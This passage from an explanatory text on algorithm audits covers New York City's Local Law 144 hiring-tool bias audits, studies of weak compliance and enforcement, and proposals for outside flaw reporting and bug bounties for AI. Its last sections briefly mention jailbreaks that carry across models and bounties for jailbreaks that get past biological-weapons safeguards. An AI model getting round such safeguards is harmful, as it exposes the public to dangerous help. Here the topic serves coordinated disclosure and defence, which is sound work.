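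*Gender Shades* reported a simple error rate for named products, and anyone with access to the software could repeat the measurement. Many audits lack these advantages. If an audit reports a vague finding about a chatbot's tone, the company may not know what to change, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it changed anything.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make bias audits routine for software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially helps to make them. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

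New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main measurement. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of applicants it selects from each group and then computes

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. In one of the department's examples, a tool selected 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the highest rate of any group, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%). The ratio for Black men is 42.0 / 52.2, or about 0.81. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and deserves investigation.

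If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the department's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", three-quarters of Hispanic men scored above the median, compared with a quarter of Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33.

Small groups can make the ratios misleading. In the first example, the lowest ratio was 0.789, for Native American women, but only 17 applied and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one did. Without this group, the lowest ratio would be about 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. The auditor would still have to publish the omitted group's number of applicants and selection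 rate, and justify leaving it out. Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval would be more informative than reporting it alone or omitting it.

Even a precise ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1. The required categories also leave out age and disability, so a tool could reject most older applicants and still do well in the audit. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

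Because the audit must come before the tool's first use, an employer using the tool for the first time has no results of its own to give the auditor. It is allowed to use data from other employers or test data instead, but a tool that treats a bank's applicants evenly may not do the same for a hospital's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude data from certain periods, as long as it discloses this in the report.

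### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for these documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have sent notices by email. Others may have decided that their software was exempt. The law applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit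 has broken the law or is exempt from it.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit may give evidence to people who want to sue. The published ratios therefore can't be used to estimate how fair hiring software is in general.

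*Null Compliance* identifies two other weaknesses. The duties fall on employers, but most of them lease the software from a vendor that holds the training data and controls the model. The city also has no central collection of audits, so the students had to search each employer's website. A public register would make the search easier, but it would still miss any employer that wrongly considers itself exempt. The city could find those employers only by asking employers which tools they use and how.

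### Who checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an assessment of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

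Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the extra problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. Their firm sells such audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account gives the same totals. The department had generally not used its own written procedure or asked the city's technology office for help. It also took its list of 32 companies from Cornell University and ACLU publications that identified employers with published audits, so even a careful review would have missed employers that published nothing.

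The department relied mainly on complaints, but few people complained, and some who tried would not have reached it. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that doesn't receive complaints or look for violations itself would see little evidence of them even if they were widespread.

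*Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the department did have this power but rarely used it.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter most where employers have never published an audit, because the department will still depend on job seekers to notice.

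Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made scrutiny of decisions by algorithms one of the department's priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

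### Reporting faults from outside

A member of the public who finds a fault may not know where to report it, whereas hired auditors report to a client. Under a well-known procedure in software security, a researcher privately tells the company about a weakness, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Some companies also pay for useful reports, in schemes called bug bounties. *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms*, a report from AJL (the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group), draws lessons from these schemes for finding and repairing harms caused by algorithms.

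*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules while testing and describe each flaw on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security weaknesses, and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

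The standard form would help a developer reproduce the fault. Faults are harder to reproduce in a chatbot than in most software because its answers vary, so a useful report would say how many times the researcher tried the prompt and how often the chatbot failed. Outsiders may not know which version they tested, since a company can update a model without telling its users, but they can at least record the date and time.

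Legal protection would address the kind of retaliation researchers faced in 2021, when Facebook disabled their accounts. But it would need limits. For example, a researcher might reasonably try to get a chatbot to reveal invented medical records, but not real patients' records.

Coordination matters because several companies may have the same flaw. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and many products may run on the same model. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes once that company has fixed the flaw, attackers can use the published details against the others.

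Developers had adopted parts of this idea by 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had offered rewards for jailbreaks that got past their safeguards on biological weapons. Those schemes would not reward someone who found that a chatbot gives poor medical advice to Spanish speakers. In November 2026, the Belfer Center study still called for formal procedures for response and follow-up, so a general system was probably not in place by then.
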